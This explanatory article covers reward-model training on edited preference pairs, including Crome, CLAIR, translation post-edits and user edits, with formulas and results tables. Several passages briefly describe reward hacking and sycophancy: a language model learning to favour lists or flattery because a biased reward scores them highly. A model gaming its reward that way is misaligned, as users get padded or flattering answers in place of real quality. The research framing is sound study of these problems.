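A reward model scores responses to a question, and developers use the score, called the reward, to train a language model or to pick the best of several responses. The reward model learns from preference pairs, which are two responses to the same question, one of them marked as better by a person or another model. When an editor is told to correct a mistake in a response, or to insert one, the original and edited versions form such a pair, and the instruction already determines which should be marked as better.

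The standard way to learn from these pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

*P*(A beats B) = *σ*(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),  where *σ*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*t*))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the chance for the higher-reward response to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

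A recorded preference doesn't include the reason for it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of responses from Skywork, a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair was formatted as a list, annotators had preferred it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can therefore fit these preferences better by scoring lists higher, whether annotators liked the format or the content that came with it. A language model trained to earn high rewards may then write lists where prose would be better, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

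### What one pair teaches a linear reward

As an illustration, suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of two features, accuracy and length. Let **d** be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, and let *P* be the probability that the model gave to the recorded preference. One training step of size *η* changes the weights by

*η*(1 − *P*)**d**

Each weight changes in proportion to the difference in its own feature. If the preferred response is one unit more accurate and one unit longer, **d** is (1, 1) and both weights rise equally. If an editor has corrected a mistake without changing the length, **d** is (1, 0) and only the accuracy weight rises. With both weights at 1 and *η* at 1, one such edited pair raises the accuracy weight to 1.27 and leaves the length weight at 1, where it would stay however many more of these pairs were added.

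An unedited word like "horror" loses its weight in a classifier trained on edited pairs. A reward model is trained on comparisons, where anything the two responses share cancels out, so training does not change the word's weight.

Unlearning a preference for length takes pairs that differ only in length, with a tie as the label. If Δ is the difference between the two rewards, the loss for a tie is

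−½ log *σ*(Δ) − ½ log *σ*(−Δ)

This loss is smallest when Δ is zero. A training step changes the weights by −*η*(*σ*(Δ) − ½)**d**. With **d** = (0, 1), the first step lowers the length weight from 1 to 0.77, and the second lowers it to 0.59. The steps shrink as the weight approaches zero, and a negative weight would rise toward zero in the same way.

Edited pairs can still affect the length weight indirectly if ordinary pairs stay in the training set. Suppose accuracy and length always go together in the ordinary pairs, and the more accurate, longer response wins 73% of the time. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these pairs equally well. Training on edited pairs raises the accuracy weight, which makes the sum too large, so training on the ordinary pairs lowers both weights. But the corrected version wins every edited pair, so the accuracy weight keeps rising, and the length weight can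 fall below zero, which makes the model penalize length.

Real edits often change the length too. If correcting a mistake takes an extra sentence of explanation, **d** might be (1, 0.5), so the length weight rises half as much as the accuracy weight. A neural network also has no fixed list of features, so the illustration applies to it only roughly.

### Crome

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes Crome, a method that combines both kinds of pair. The researchers started with about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write the edits.

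Gemini first lists five attributes that determine the quality of an answer to a given question. For a request for a table of two possible causes of global warming, it listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the question. Formatting and length are the usual examples of spurious features, but both matter here because the user asked for a table and padding makes an answer worse.

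Gemini rewrites the rejected answer to improve one attribute, or the preferred answer to worsen one. The rewrite is meant to leave everything else unchanged. For example, a preferred answer about global warming explains that greenhouse gases trap heat, and the less accurate version says that these gases make the sky brighter.

Crome creates neutral pairs by placing two existing answers, original or edited, under an unrelated question and labeling them a tie. For example, two answers about global warming might appear under a question about baking bread. Neither answers the question, so their differences in length and formatting should not matter. Nobody has to list the spurious features in advance. If Gemini made an answer longer while making it clearer, the same two versions can be reused under an unrelated question as a tie.

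In the linear illustration, the unrelated question removes the difference in accuracy and leaves the difference in length. But a neural network could learn a narrower rule, to ignore formatting when an answer is off topic and reward it otherwise. The paper's own explanation is that the ties teach the model a rule of this kind, to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. This is weaker than learning not to reward bullet points at all.

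The last step before training is to filter the new pairs. A reward model trained on the original pairs predicts the outcome of each new pair, and Crome keeps the pair only if the prediction differs from the target by more than 0.2. The target is 1 for the better version and 0.5 for a tie. This removes pairs from which the model would learn little, but mislabeled edits are especially likely to pass because the model's predictions will tend to differ from their labels. Further automatic checks are meant to catch these edits. The final training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original.

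Very little direct human judgment remains. People wrote the prompts, chose five attributes and set the filter's threshold. The paper calls UltraFeedback human preference data, but *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists it among datasets whose preferences come from language models.

The table shows average accuracy (%) on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known winners. RRM is an earlier method that adds a similar amount of data by mixing in responses to other questions. A pairwise model takes both responses as input and selects one, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each separately.

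| Base model and type | Original pairs only | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 |

Crome did best in every row. Its advantage over RRM came from safety questions, where it led by 6.5 to 12.4 points, and from reasoning. On ordinary chat it did slightly worse than RRM in five of the six comparisons. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the 9B pairwise model scored 74.0%, compared with 74.6% after training on the original pairs alone. Film review classifiers also did slightly worse on familiar data and better elsewhere.

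A second benchmark, reWordBench, changes the RewardBench examples in ways that should not affect which response wins, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. On this benchmark, the 9B pairwise model scored 72.7% with Crome, 64.7% with RRM and 60.0% with the original pairs only.

The ablation results are consistent with the linear illustration. Training on upgrades and degradations without any ties did worse than every version that included ties. Ties that paired answers with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from ties in which Gemini rewrote the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one but kept its original style. These ties are closer to what reWordBench tests.

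Some of the gain may come from Gemini's knowledge rather than from the design of the pairs, since correcting an answer requires knowing what is correct. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote the edits, the 9B pairwise model's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. The paper takes the remaining lead as a sign that the method matters more than the model writing the edits, although about half of the lead disappeared with the weaker model.

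The researchers also used the reward models to choose among several responses to harmful prompts. As the number of candidates grew from two to 32, the share of harmful responses chosen rose from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome and from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM. The increase was smaller with Crome, but a larger selection still gave the reward model more chances to choose a harmful response.

### Edits against length, jargon and flattery

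Bharadwaj and colleagues targeted five suspected flaws instead of listing good qualities. The flaws were length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user (sycophancy) and vagueness. To measure how each one affects a reward model's scores, they had GPT-4o rewrite responses to add the flaw, then rewrite the results to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other because a comparison with the original would also have picked up side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per flaw.

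Four reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 33.7% for people. Across all five flaws, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

To correct this, the researchers took Skywork pairs where neither response had the flaw and had GPT-4o add it to the *rejected* response. They left the preferred response and the preference label unchanged. They then trained each reward model further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per flaw, and for the list and jargon flaws they also included some ordinary conversations. The table shows the change in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

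| Flaw | Preference for the flawed version | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The training clearly brought the models closer to people on jargon and vagueness, and average scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The models' disagreement with people may have risen on lists and sycophancy. People liked lists as much as the models did, and liked sycophantic responses more than the models did, so the models had no excess preference to correct. The linear illustration shows why the training would overshoot. Every pair penalizes the flaw, so its weight keeps falling after it reaches zero,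 whereas a tie stops lowering the weight at zero.

For length, the models chose the longer version less often, but their agreement with people barely improved. The human judgments may be part of the reason. The reported agreement rates imply that the three annotators were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen between the two responses at random. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves and were unanimous on about 57% of them.

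Some of the edits also changed more than the intended feature. In the paper's example of added length, a plain sentence about exercise gains technical terms such as "muscular fortification" and new claims about cortisol. In its example of vagueness, the vague version is a list of short items with headings, while the specific version is prose. These reward models chose the more structured response 89.5% of the time, so part of their apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for lists. GPT-4o wrote both the training edits and the test edits from the same prompts, which favors the retrained models.

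A deliberate edit can only target a flaw that someone already suspects. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) instead uses the reward model to find responses that it scores wrongly. A language model trained to give good responses proposes likely next words, and the method repeatedly picks ones that lower the reward. The result should be a good response with a low score. A model trained on reversed preferences is used similarly to produce bad responses with high scores. Adding these responses to the training data with the correct preference made reward models more robust on average to changes such as padding and misspelling. The labels are less certain than those of a deliberate edit, because they depend on the first model writing good responses and the second writing bad ones.

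### Minimal revisions as preference pairs

In 2024, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from close pairs than from loosely related ones. In their method, CLAIR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered a question, and GPT-4-turbo revised the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while copying everything that needed no correction. The revision counts as the preferred response.

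The researchers also trained a language model on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model itself, defining a response's reward as the increase in its log probability since training began, multiplied by a constant. The two versions of an edited response are identical up to the first change, so that shared text cancels out when their rewards are subtracted. DPO only widens the gap between the two rewards and may lower the probability of both responses, so the researchers also tried objectives that control whether each probability rises or falls, including one that raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the other's.

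They compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs from the same 32,000 questions. The table shows the percentage of all the words in the two responses that appear in both. It also shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. The gains come from the best of 18 checkpoints.

| Source of the pairs | Shared words (%) | June version, best objective | August version, best objective | June version, DPO |
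|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.1 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Two Llama answers, GPT-4-turbo picks | 39.1 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Answers from other models, already judged | 18.1 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama answer, new GPT-4-turbo answer preferred | 24.4 | 2.5 | 5.1 | −5.0 |

The most informative comparison is between CLAIR and the last row, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred response in both. With the objective that suited CLAIR best, revisions raised accuracy on the June version by 7.7 points, while new answers lowered it by 1.7. CLAIR's advantage over pairs of Llama answers is less certain, because it was 3 points on one version of the benchmark and 0.6 on the other, and it reversed under DPO. The revisions were only slightly closer to their originals than two independent Llama answers were to each other.

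The revisions changed style as well as content. One corrected the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three, but also added a remark about the city being a culinary capital. The researchers rejected revisions that changed the length too much, yet the best CLAIR model still wrote answers about 520 characters longer than before training. Training on pairs of Llama answers with the same objective added 484 characters, so minimal revision did not prevent the usual growth in length. The researchers suggest telling the reviser not to lengthen the answer.

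### People's own edits

People who write with a language model often correct its output, and the original and corrected versions can form a preference pair. Developers also request such edits. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annotators comparing answers about images could correct inaccuracies in the answer they preferred. Editing was optional because it reduces how much data annotators can produce. For other pairs, a language model created the rejected response by inserting subtle errors into a good answer, such as a wrong object or a mistake in a calculation.

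Professional translators routinely correct machine translations. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue that these corrections are more reliable than ordinary comparisons because the editor writes the second version to improve on the first. They trained a language model on 7,000 English-German and 9,290 English-Russian examples. Editors had left 6.4% of the German translations and 56.7% of the Russian ones unchanged, so these contain no preference between two versions.

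The table gives scores from XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation quality. Imitation means training the model to reproduce the corrected translation. Preference training teaches it to favor that version over the uncorrected one.

| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| Imitation only | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Preference only | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| Imitation, then both together | 97.6 | 94.8 |

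Before training, the model often translated its instructions, rather than the source text, into Russian. Preference training alone did little to fix this. It teaches the model which of two translations is better, but can leave the model unlikely to produce either. Once the model had learned to translate by imitation, preference training added about a point for Russian and half a point for German.

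*HelpSteer3* (2025) reports that a model trained to imitate human edits of responses often just copied the original. Human editors keep most of the early words, so copying is correct for most of the words the model has to predict. The remedy was preference data that ranked a good edit above either a bad edit or an unedited copy.

Users' edits seldom change only one quality. Someone who corrects a date in a draft email may also shorten the email and make it less formal, and all three changes then count as improvements in the preference pair. This is useful for training a personal assistant, since the user may care about length and tone, but it can teach a general reward model to apply one person's taste to everyone.

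Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, work out when user edits fit the Bradley-Terry model. The chance that a user changes response A into B, divided by the chance of the reverse change, must equal the ratio of the two responses' probabilities under an ideal model. A user who only ever improves responses violates this condition, because it requires users to sometimes replace a better response with a worse one, at a particular rate.

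They tested the idea with language models playing the users, each with hidden preferences about style. Some users edited for all their preferences at once and others for only a few at a time. The table shows how much a user who applied every preference still had to edit after training, relative to response length, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
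|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation only | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference only (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation worked much better for summaries when the edits were complete, since a partial edit is a poor example of what the user wants. With partial edits, preference training did better than imitation, since these edits still show the right direction. Combining the two methods gave by far the best summaries but did not improve emails when the edits were partial. Models trained with DPO, alone or combined with imitation, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so Misra and colleagues had to cut off the repetition before measuring the results.
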